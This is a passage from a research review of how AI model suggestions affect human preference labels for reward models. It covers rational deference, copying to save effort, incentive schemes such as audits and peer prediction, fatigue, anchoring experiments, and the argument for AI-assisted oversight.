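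The stake is what the rater loses if an audit finds the label wrong. If the stake is $1, the developer audits 5% of labels, and reading raises the chance of a correct label by seven percentage points, then reading is worth $1 × 0.05 × 0.07 = $0.0035 to the rater. At $15 an hour, the minute spent reading costs $0.25, about 71 times as much. To make reading worth the rater's time, the developer would have to raise the stake to about $71, or audit every label with a stake of $3.57.

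Removing the suggestion does not fix this. An unassisted rater who doesn't read can only guess, so reading gains 32 points, but that gain is worth less than two cents. Raters who do read must therefore have other reasons, such as pride in their work or fear of losing it. Let V be the total value of a correct label to the rater, in dollars, including those reasons. Reading is worthwhile if V is above $0.78 for an unassisted pair, or above $3.57 for an assisted one. A rater with a V of $1 therefore copies the suggestion when there is one and reads only when there isn't.

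If c is the cost of reading, the rater copies whenever

α ≥ q − c/V.

When reading is free, this is the ordinary deference threshold, α ≥ q. With c at $0.25 and V at $1, the threshold drops from 82% to 57%. Suggestions can then make even a single label worse, which cannot happen when raters defer only to a model more accurate than they are. For example, copying a 60% accurate suggestion lowers the label's accuracy from 82% to 60%. The rater still copies it, because doing so saves $0.25 and the lost 22 points are worth only $0.22 to them.

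Costs also reduce overrides. The rater from the previous section, who was 85% accurate on easy pairs and 55% accurate on hard ones, improved on a 75% accurate suggestion by five points by reading the pairs and overruling the suggestion when they were sure. If they have to read a pair to find out whether it is easy, reading is worthwhile only when V is at least $5.

In the 1992 cascade model, every person has a signal, so the developer could recover it by asking for the rater's own judgement before showing the suggestion. If raters copy to save effort, they have no signal to recover. Asking first may still help, because reading gains them 32 points when no answer is on the screen, instead of seven. But the first answer has to matter too, since raters who know that only their final label matters can guess first and copy later. First answers should be about as accurate as careful unassisted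 labels if raters were rationally deferring, and close to guesses if they were not reading. Stakes and audits should also affect copying done to save effort, but they make no difference to a rater who already has a signal and wants to be right.

### Herding when signals cost something

*Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) extends the theory of herding to people who must pay for their signals. It starts from the principle that people buy information only if it could change what they do. In the 1992 example with p = 0.7, this is enough to stop person 2 from buying a signal. The signal could at most cancel out person 1's choice, so person 2 is right 70% of the time with or without it. If a signal costs even one cent, person 2 and everyone after do better to copy. The whole sequence is then right 70% of the time, compared with 75% when signals are free and people break ties with a coin.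 If raters see a suggestion that is at least 70% accurate from the start, even person 1 has no reason to read the responses.

In Ali's general model, people differ in how much effort they need to get information, and they can choose among tests of different quality. Wrong herds are sure to break eventually only if, however firm the public belief, some people still find it worth the effort to get information that could overturn it. With a few fixed options, that information must be strong enough to change someone's choice, but on a continuous scale where every change of belief shifts the best answer slightly, weak information that takes little effort is enough. A rater choosing between A and B needs strong information, and few can get it easily unless they recognise an error on sight.

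Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, studied people who predict a quantity after seeing a noisy average of earlier predictions, and who choose how much effort to put into gathering their own information. They found that public information grows without limit only if the marginal effort of gathering private information starts at zero. Otherwise the precision of public information stays below a ceiling. For raters the marginal effort probably starts above zero, because they have to read a good part of both replies before they learn anything about which is better. Burguet and Vives also show that for a planner who values the future almost as much as the present, the best level of precision tends to infinity, while the level people reach on their own stays bounded. Labelling has a similar division between effort and benefit, since the rater does the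 reading and the developer and the users of later models benefit.

### Audits, bonuses and gold answers

Developers can give raters more reason to read by checking their work, usually with gold questions, which are pairs with known answers mixed in among the rest. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pay preference annotators based on such checks. It models an annotator who chooses what share of pairs to treat carefully and labels the others at random. It then measures how far the developer's outcome falls short of the ideal in which effort is perfectly visible. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, this shortfall shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of labels checked. If the annotator gets a fixed bonus for passing a test, it shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Checking 100 labels instead of 25 therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with proportional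 pay, and to a little over two fifths with a bonus.

The bonus works less well because annotators adjust their effort to it. As the test becomes more reliable, a diligent annotator can take less care with little risk of failing, so their effort falls towards the minimum needed to pass.

People may legitimately prefer different replies, so the same paper also proposes judging annotators by their consistency with themselves instead of their agreement with an expert. This works if careless annotators label at random, but when a suggestion is on the screen they can copy it, which makes their labels highly consistent. Copied labels also bias the data towards the model's suggestions, whereas random labels only add noise.

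Gold questions can also fail to detect copying. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, choose as gold questions the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched more than 90% of human labels among the most certain tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a crowdwork platform, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators more sharply than obvious attention checks that told annotators which option to select. But another model's suggestions are likely to be right on these pairs, so an annotator who copied every suggestion would pass most of the gold questions.

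Gold answers that people made with the help of suggestions are worse still. Suppose those people simply copied the suggestions. A rater who reads, and is right 82% of the time, then matches the gold answer on only 66% of pairs if the rater's and the model's errors are independent, while a rater who copies always matches it. The "accuracy gained" in the formula becomes a loss of 34 points, so more frequent audits make reading less attractive. Even if all the other gold answers are perfect, copying scores better than reading once copied answers make up about 17% of the gold set. This is a practical concern because Skywork's gold annotators could see verdicts and consult chatbots.

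### Pay that rewards agreement

When a project has no gold answers, it can pay raters a bonus for matching one another. If they all see the same suggestion, copying it is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can earn more by doing something else while the others copy. A rater who expects everyone else to copy would lose the bonus by overruling the suggestion, even when they know it is wrong.

Careful reading can also be an equilibrium, but it pays less than copying, because two raters who both copy match every time without doing any work. Two careful readers who are each right 82% of the time match on 70.5% of pairs. If one of them copied the 75% accurate suggestion instead, they would match on 66%. Reading raises the match rate by only 4.5 points, so the bonus would have to be about $5.60 a label to cover a minute's work.

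Reputation can have the same effect as a bonus. In the model by Scharfstein and Stein that Banerjee contrasted with his own, able managers tend to receive the same information, while inept managers receive noise. An employer therefore treats agreement as a sign of ability, and a manager who makes the same mistake as others loses less standing than one who errs alone. Similarly, a supervisor of raters might not know the right answers but know that good raters, who are 90% accurate, match the suggested label on 70% of pairs, while raters who guess match it on 50%. Each override then cuts the supervisor's odds that the rater is good by 40%, whether or not the override was correct.

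Peer prediction is an attempt to pay raters only for informative agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, developed a version for workers whose accuracy depends on their effort. Under this type of scheme, two raters gain a point if they agree on the same item and lose one if their labels on two different items agree. Raters who answer A to everything therefore earn nothing. But raters who copy a model's suggestions can earn more than careful readers, because the suggestions vary from item to item as real judgements do. If A and B are equally often right, two careful readers who agree on 70% of items score 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 on average, while two copiers score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

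Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a true answer exists even though nobody can observe it. On a question of taste, an honest rater may hold a minority view, and then paying for agreement penalises honesty. Raters also perceive shades of quality that an A-or-B label can't express. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) treats the rater's impression as a number and assumes the label depends on whether that number is above or below a cut-off. It finds that only certain cut-offs are stable under a given payment rule.

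Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when raters share an easily observed signal, no payment rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium for everybody. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Judging an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is, and graders who all mark by length will agree perfectly. A model's suggestion is even easier to coordinate on than length, because it already has the form of an answer.

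Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme that checks a random share of the reports against a trusted evaluator's and pays a flat rate for the rest. It makes honest effort the best choice whatever other graders do, and it needs fewer trusted evaluations than a mixture of spot checks and peer prediction. It fails if the trusted evaluator has copied the suggestion.

Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an early experiment in which crowdworkers could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon settled on untruthful reports that paid better, and people with no financial reason to be honest told the truth more often than they did. Honesty took no effort in that game, and the players had many rounds in which to find a common strategy. Raters who all see the same model verdict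 would have a common strategy from the first pair they label, which is to copy the verdict.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Their score compares raters only across items on which a model gave the same verdict. A rater who copies that verdict scores zero, because they agree with others no more often on the same item than on different ones. In the running example, two careful readers would score 0.15.

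Zhang and colleagues tested the method on toxicity labels and on 10,461 human comparisons of LLM answers. They replaced some of the real labellers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference data, their method scored a real labeller above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. Before this correction, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human's than one expert's labels were to another's, so simply paying labellers for agreement would have rewarded copying GPT-4.

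The correction is weaker if a cheating rater uses a different model from the developer's, and it may not catch raters who read the pair and then blend their own view with the model's. In assisted labelling, the developer does know which suggestion each rater saw. But the score measures only how much human information is missing. A rater who read carefully and then rationally deferred on every pair would also score zero, so the developer can't use the score to tell whether a rater was lazy.

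Paying raters for honesty may also make the final model worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between making truthful reporting the raters' best strategy and getting the best final model when training on human feedback.

### Raters who consult a chatbot without saying so

Raters can also get suggestions from outside the project by pasting the prompt and two replies into a chatbot. This takes perhaps 15 seconds, or $0.06 of paid time at $15 an hour, and may produce a more accurate verdict than reading the replies for a minute. The dataset then records the label as unassisted.

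Figures on how common this is come mainly from writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, used LLMs to summarise texts. That figure is old, and it may not carry over to preference labels, where a choice between A and B leaves no prose for detection software to examine. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, includes questions about what made them suspect LLM use and which detection tools they tried. Only researchers who had collected free-text answers saw those questions. (Another question was whether respondents had used generative AI to fill in the survey.)

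Agreement rates are unlikely to reveal hidden copying. Suppose 40% of the raters on a supposedly unassisted project copy the same chatbot, which is right 75% of the time, and the others read carefully and are right 82% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters then agree on 73% of pairs, compared with 70.5% if everyone read carefully. In an experiment on suggestions, if raters in the unassisted group consult chatbots, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of suggestions.

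Careless work is fairly common even where nobody reports chatbot use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and LLMs at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its researchers excluded 23 of 41 crowdworkers, citing inattention and poor annotations, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Local students cost $69 per 100. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts, but the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

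### An experiment on effort, pay and AI suggestions

The most direct test of these ideas used a data-extraction task rather than preference labelling. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables. Each table came with a suggested emissions figure for one year and one category, supposedly extracted by an AI, which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made on similar tables. They scored participants on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

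The experiment varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

Having to enter the right value led participants to reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, as expected if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. At least half of the rejections that the requirement prevented must therefore have been mistaken. The requirement made rejecting a suggestion more work but did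 not change the effort of reading the table, so the result mostly concerns people who had looked and were unsure. Preference-labelling projects that require a written reason for every override add similar work.

The bonus had no effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best on a hard task, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Its size alone could explain the result. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 for ten tables, which is worth less than a penny per table. They spent about 55 seconds on each table, and that time is worth about 15 pence at £10 an hour. A bonus this small should change very little under the cost-of-checking formula.

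Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants already had firm beliefs about AI, or that they judged each table afresh. Participants who tracked the AI's accuracy should have trusted it less after three errors, but only if they noticed them.

Participants clearly did not copy every suggestion. Someone who did would have been right on three of the seven scored tables, or 43%, whereas participants were right on 66% to 68%. They also noticed 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be detected only by understanding the reporting rules. People who never looked at the tables would have missed every kind of error equally often. Most participants evidently formed a private signal, though it was poor on the hardest tables.

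Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The sceptics' advantage depends partly on the design, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a 95% accurate model, they would have fewer errors to catch and more correct suggestions to reject by mistake. Both accounts of copying can explain the pattern, since a person who believes the AI is accurate has good reason to defer to it and little to gain from checking it.

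Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. They could count missed errors but not measure over-reliance, which requires knowing how the same people would have done unaided. Participants also spent only about nine minutes on the tables, too short for fatigue to build up.

### Fatigue and the deference threshold

Fatigue lowers q during a session, so a rater can cross the deference threshold partway through. Suppose a rater starts the day with a q of 82% and loses two points an hour, while the suggestions stay at 75%. The rater does best to follow their own reading for the first three and a half hours and to copy after that. The accuracy of a single label then falls to 75% over those hours and stays there however tired the rater gets.

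Panels lose much more accuracy. If five raters tire together, their majority goes from being right 91% of the time when q is 76% to 75% once q falls below α and they all copy. Tiredness probably also makes each minute of reading feel harder, so a rater whose V is modest may start copying long before q falls to α. Practice, however, can raise q over the same hours.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* uses data with a timestamp for every label. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native Setswana-speaking students classify 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students saw no AI suggestions. Over seven batches, their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. They gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were labelling automatically,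 though the trend was weaker for one student.

Other details fit fatigue less well. The students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that fall came before agreement dropped, and they did not disagree more on tweets they labelled faster. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to exams and deadlines, which spread the later batches over several weeks. If the students had compared notes, that would also produce near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute, and the timestamps cannot rule this out.

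The study covers weeks of work, not one long session, and it measures agreement, not accuracy. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing research in which performance fell with session length and repetition. Their data also suggest a problem for anyone monitoring assisted labels. Tired raters agree less when they work without suggestions, so a project can treat falling agreement as a warning. If they see suggestions, they should converge on the model's verdict, so agreement would rise and the work would appear to be improving.

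In this model, a tired rater still wants the better reply but is worse at finding it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions might change what raters prefer. They define a "rater state shift" as a systematic, sustained change in a rater's state during annotation, where state includes mood, attention and self-control. Their main example is strain from repeated exposure to distressing material. They predict that strained raters will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, especially when the prompt concerns distress or loneliness.

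Collecting more labels would not remove such a shift. If it affects raters who supply 20% of the labels, and raises their chance of preferring the validating reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that reply rises by three points. For an evenly matched pair, the reward model would then score the validating reply 0.12 higher than the other. Training a chatbot against the reward model can enlarge the effect, depending on how strongly the training penalises departures from the original model. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a penalty weight of 0.1 would more than triple the odds that the chatbot gives the validating reply rather than the other. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 whose responses have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

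All of these figures are illustrations, and the hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and public sources don't establish whether the same workers also compare chatbot replies or, if they do, whether the strain carries over. The most direct test would track each rater's preferences against their cumulative exposure to distressing material, but only developers and their contractors hold the necessary records. The test would also need labels made without model suggestions, because the labels of a rater who copies every suggestion wouldn't reflect a shift in that rater's own preferences.

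## The view that the suggestion anchors judgement

A rater can read both replies carefully, have no particular trust in the model, and still give a different label because a suggestion was on the screen. On this view, the label shifts because of how and when the suggestion appears. Rational deference should stop when the suggestion is less accurate than the rater, and copying to save effort should decrease when raters are better paid for reading. Anchoring could persist in both cases.

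### Anchors, automation bias and defaults

Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which tests language models for the same bias, uses this 20-point gap as its human benchmark. The number on the wheel carried no information about the answer, so a rational person would have ignored it. A rational rater would likewise ignore a verdict from a coin toss, which has α = 0.5 and adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the log-odds. Anchoring also affects experts, although Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* that the effect is weaker in them than in the early experiments.

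Automation bias is a habit of accepting a system's output without checking it. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) describe how annotators can develop this habit after a long run of good suggestions, when mistakes carry no immediate penalty. A rational rater also trusts a model with a good record but overrules it when their own evidence on a pair is strong enough, whereas a rater with automation bias has stopped looking for that evidence. Beck and colleagues found that annotators who like AI correct its labels less often.

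A default effect is a tendency to leave a pre-selected option unchanged. Suppose some raters see a statement that A is better, while others see the box for A already ticked. Both groups get the same evidence, so rational deference predicts the same labels. Default effects are harder to separate from the other accounts, because a rater may also leave the box ticked to avoid an extra click or because the tick looks like a recommendation.

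Even a small pull toward the suggested reply matters when it affects every rater. Suppose unassisted raters are right 70% of the time, and a suggestion adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the suggested reply, regardless of its quality. Raters are then right 79% of the time when the suggestion is right and 59% when it is wrong. If a coin toss picks the suggestion, a single label is right 69% of the time, only one point less than without suggestions. The accuracy of a five-rater majority falls further, from 83.7% to 79.8%, because the same suggestion pulls all five raters in the same direction. A reward model trained on these labels also scores the suggested reply 0.5 too high.

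If suggestions anchor judgement, a suggestion should also have less influence if the rater sees it after forming an impression than if the rater sees it first.

### Two parsers and three answer keys

The clearest evidence that annotators are pulled towards one particular machine's output comes from grammar annotation. Linguists often build datasets by correcting the output of a parser, a program that marks how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Berzak and colleagues tested how this practice affects the finished annotations. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several more months of practice.

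For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third student corrected the output of one parser, Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting answer keys. The score is the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right type of link.

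| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the first key, and each outscored the other against the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher against the key made from the other's output than it had against the first key, which suggests that reviewers left in errors that both parsers made.

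Rational deference does not explain this well. Reviewers accepted about 95% of the links that other students had written from scratch, while the parsers matched the from-scratch key on only 82%, so the parsers were probably below the deference threshold. The corrected keys were also worse. When the two keys differed, a fifth student, judging blind, preferred the from-scratch key 57% to 64% of the time. This rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed, but was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed it.

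Saving effort remains a possible explanation, because correcting a word took more typing and thought than approving it. This was true even though reviewers had to delete a mark to approve each word, a step meant to stop them from skipping it. The from-scratch key isn't neutral, because its reviewer may have been anchored on another student's work, but that would not explain why each parser came out ahead when scored against the key based on its own output.

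### One codebook and four screens

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, varied the display of model suggestions in a text-coding task, where annotators tick every theme that applies to a passage. The passages were quotes from recorded community conversations in New York, about COVID-19 and vaccines, and in Boston, about local issues before a mayoral election. The New York codebook listed and defined 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. They recruited 410 annotators, took 200 quotes from each city, and had five people code each quote in each condition.

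On the New York quotes they compared four screens:

- The control screen had no suggestions.
- The text screen listed GPT-4's labels under the quote after the words "Suggested tags:".
- The disclosure screen was the same except that it read "Suggested tags from AI:".
- The highlighted screen showed GPT-4's labels in colour among the answer options.

They also repeated the text condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and with GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston quotes.

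The main measure was the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose. A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of these labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the screen. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest on the highlighted screen. When the suggestions came from Llama, a majority chose 65% of them and all five chose 30%.

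These annotators did not copy every suggestion, because then all five would have chosen every suggested label. They seem to have discriminated between suggestions. If each annotator had the same 70% chance of accepting every suggestion, a majority would choose 84% of the suggested labels, close to the observed figure, but all five would choose only 17%. All five actually chose 28% to 38%, which implies that some suggestions were accepted by nearly everyone while others were often rejected.

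Annotators took 54 seconds per quote on the control screen, and longer when they saw suggestions, at 78 seconds on the text screen, 79 on the disclosure screen and 66 on the highlighted one. This is evidence against the view that they were simply saving effort, since they could have finished much faster by ticking the suggested boxes without reading. But the times aren't directly comparable, because assisted annotators also had to rate the suggestions for each quote. If that took 20 seconds, the coding itself was eight seconds faster than on the control screen with highlighted labels, and no faster with text. Assisted annotators also failed the comprehension checks no more often than the control group did. These checks used quotes on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed, so they could detect annotators who weren't reading, but not those whose judgement had shifted on the hard cases.

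The way the suggestions were displayed may also have affected how annotators labelled. GPT-4's labels, and so their accuracy, were the same on every screen, but agreement among all five annotators varied by ten points between screens. If annotators were deferring rationally, agreement should not have varied like this unless colour made a label seem more reliable. However, Schroeder and colleagues tested the highlighted screen against the control but not against the text screens, so chance may explain part of the gap. Annotators found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

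Assisted labels also made the models look much better. F1 combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, and 1 is perfect. Against the unassisted majority's labels, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44. When labels made with each model's own suggestions were used as the truth, both scored 0.79, although neither model's output had changed. The content of the data changed as well. Unassisted majorities found 4 of the 200 quotes in which speakers had based health decisions on data, while majorities who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19. A public health researcher would draw different conclusions about vaccination from the two sets of labels.

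### Marks on the page and the score that follows

A suggestion can influence annotators even if they don't copy it. Zouhar and colleagues hired professional translators to mark the errors in machine translations from English into German and then give each translation a score from 0 to 100. In one version, a GPT-4-based tool had already marked likely errors, which the translators could keep, change or delete. The tool didn't suggest scores, but with its marks the average score was 76.7, compared with 81.8 without them, and two translators' scores for the same text agreed more closely.

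This could be anchoring, since marks draw attention to a translation's faults. But a translator who learns about a real error ought to lower the score, so the shift doesn't prove bias. The tests for automation bias were more direct. Translators removed and added marks at a steady rate throughout the job, so their vigilance did not fade. The researchers also planted unmarked nonsense in some translations. Translators with AI marks caught it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, but they were less likely than the other group to score the spoiled translation below the intact one. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks just before such a test and 73% just after. Seeing the AI miss an obvious error made them more sceptical, which fits rational deference better than habit.

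In the closest study of chatbot replies, *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot output. They found more consistent ratings in two experimental conditions and think anchoring may be the cause, but greater accuracy would also make ratings more consistent.

### Preferences that follow the number on the screen

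One set of experiments does concern preference labels, though they compared routes in a simple driving game rather than text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) first taught people the rules. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50. Participants then saw two short stretches of driving from the same starting point and chose the better one.

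There are two reasonable ways to choose. Partial return is the sum of the points earned during the stretch. Regret is the number of points lost by driving less than perfectly, counting the effect on the rest of the journey:

regret = best possible total from the start − (points earned so far + best possible total from the end of the stretch)

Suppose one driver makes three moves straight towards the destination and earns −3. Another makes three moves in the opposite direction, picks up a coin on the way and earns −2. The second driver has the higher partial return, but is now six moves further from the destination than the first. The coin offsets only one of those moves, so the second driver's regret is 5, compared with 0 for the first. The logistic formula used for reward models predicts that people will prefer the detour 73% of the time if they judge by partial return, and less than 1%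 of the time if they judge by regret.

In the main experiment, 39 people saw the partial return for each stretch of driving, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither number. Those who saw a number were not told to use it. Both of these groups gave preferences that fitted the displayed quantity better than the control group's preferences did (p < 0.01). Reward functions learned from their labels also tended to lead to near-optimal driving more often.

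Both numbers were correct, and participants could in principle have worked out either from the rules, so the groups had equally accurate information. The display changed the standard by which they judged. This is hard to describe as deference to a better-informed source, but it may not be anchoring either. The question was "Which shows better behavior?", and a participant could sensibly take the number on the screen as a hint about what "better" meant. Because no group saw a wrong number, the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed one.

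Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" rather than which path they preferred moved preferences towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved preferences towards regret, but not significantly. In a later version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to favour a third standard significantly shifted preferences towards regret instead, so designers can influence labels in ways they did not intend.

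The same mechanism could operate when people compare chatbot replies. Model-written notes on what makes a good reply, like those in the Skywork project, could determine whether an annotator rewards brevity or thoroughness, even though the notes contain no verdict to copy.

### Removing noise or removing disagreement

Suggestions may make labels more alike by removing careless errors or by removing real differences of opinion. Suppose 30% of people prefer reply B, and every rater records the wrong choice one time in ten. B then gets 34% of the labels, two raters agree 55% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.66 in favour of A. If a suggestion for A only prevents the errors, B gets 30%, agreement rises to 58% and the gap becomes 0.85, which is correct. If it also leads half of the people who prefer B to choose A, B gets 15%, agreement rises to 74.5% and the gap roughly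 doubles to 1.73. A developer who tracks only agreement would think the second result was better.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) tried to measure arbitrary disagreement separately from real differences of opinion in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a pilot study they presented at a 2026 workshop. Eighteen volunteers divided surveillance videos into events, named each event and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed events and labels. The start of an event is often arbitrary to within a second or so, but people can genuinely disagree about whether the event is abnormal.

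Suggestions made the volunteers 23% faster. They also reduced the spread of start times for matching events by 27% and of end times by 42%. The variety of labels, measured as entropy, hardly changed, going from 1.18 to 1.17 for event names and from 0.64 to 0.60 for normal-or-abnormal labels. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly gave the volunteers initial timings to edit.

Entropy is a weak test of anchoring, however, because it measures how evenly the labels are spread, not which labels people chose. If a suggestion turned a 60–40 split in favour of "normal" into a 60–40 split in favour of "abnormal", the entropy would not change. Labels from both conditions were equally close to the consensus on each video, but that consensus included the assisted labels. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that 18 people are too few to rule out the loss of minority views.

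The editing records contain evidence both for and against anchoring. Volunteers left only 24% of the model's proposed events unchanged and relabelled half of them, which rules out wholesale copying. But they never deleted an event. They split, merged, moved and renamed the proposed events, so they may have worked within the model's outline of the video instead of making their own. Gutiérrez and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that the volunteers were unpaid and were told to watch the whole video first, so paid raters in a hurry might edit less.

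### When the codebook is ambiguous

Following a plausible suggestion may be reasonable when the instructions leave room for several answers. Before their main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found only low to medium agreement among annotators who used the same codebooks. On an ambiguous label, an annotator's own reading may be little better than a guess (q close to 50%), so even a modestly accurate suggestion would pass the deference threshold. The researchers also instructed assisted annotators to read the suggested labels and told them they could use them, so an annotator might well have taken the suggestions as a guide to how the project wanted the codebook applied.

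Suggestions can also remind people of options they would have missed. With 20 boxes for every quote, an empty box may mean the annotator rejected the label or never thought about it. Some of the rise from 40% to more than 80% could therefore be an improvement. Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted majority as their baseline, so they could tell whether the labels changed but not whether they became more accurate. Community workers had already labelled quotes from the New York conversations, and comparing against their labels would be more informative.

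The case for following the model is weaker if it applies a label differently from how people do. Schroeder and colleagues suspect this happened with "Health Education & Support", on which GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against unassisted annotators and 0.76 against assisted ones. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with people. The two models may interpret the codebook in a similar way that differs from how its users interpret it. If so, annotators who adopt the models' interpretation become more consistent but no longer measure what the codebook's users mean by the label.

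Preference guidelines are often at least as vague as these codebooks. When they leave a convention unclear, such as whether a missing citation counts as an error, raters lose little by adopting the model's answer, and the labels become easier to interpret. But a developer who asks which of two condolence notes is kinder is paying for the rater's own answer. If an unsure rater accepts the model's choice, the label no longer records a human preference, even though the rater acted reasonably.

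## The view that suggestions improve labels

Independent labels are worth protecting only if raters are right more often than wrong. Suppose a reply contains a subtle bug that fools 60% of the people who read it. Without suggestions, each label is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority worse. If a suggestion points out the bug and 60% of raters now judge the reply correctly, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, provided they still judge independently. Suggestions can also help raters who do slightly better than chance. If each is right on 55% of pairs, a developer would need a majority vote of about 45 of them to match one suggestion that is right on 75%.

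People who defend assistance expect hard cases like these to become more common. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human ability, and they expect supervision to get harder as it does. They therefore plan to use AI to help people judge AI outputs, an approach they call amplified oversight. On this view, if a developer removes suggestions, raters will label outputs without being able to see what is wrong with them.

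In legal review, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) finds that unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. Assisted reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more from good advice than they lost from bad.

Under cascade theory too, copying a suggestion that is more accurate than the rater's own judgment improves a single label. The dispute is over whether a developer can give raters this help without losing the information in their own judgments.

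### Critiques for human evaluators

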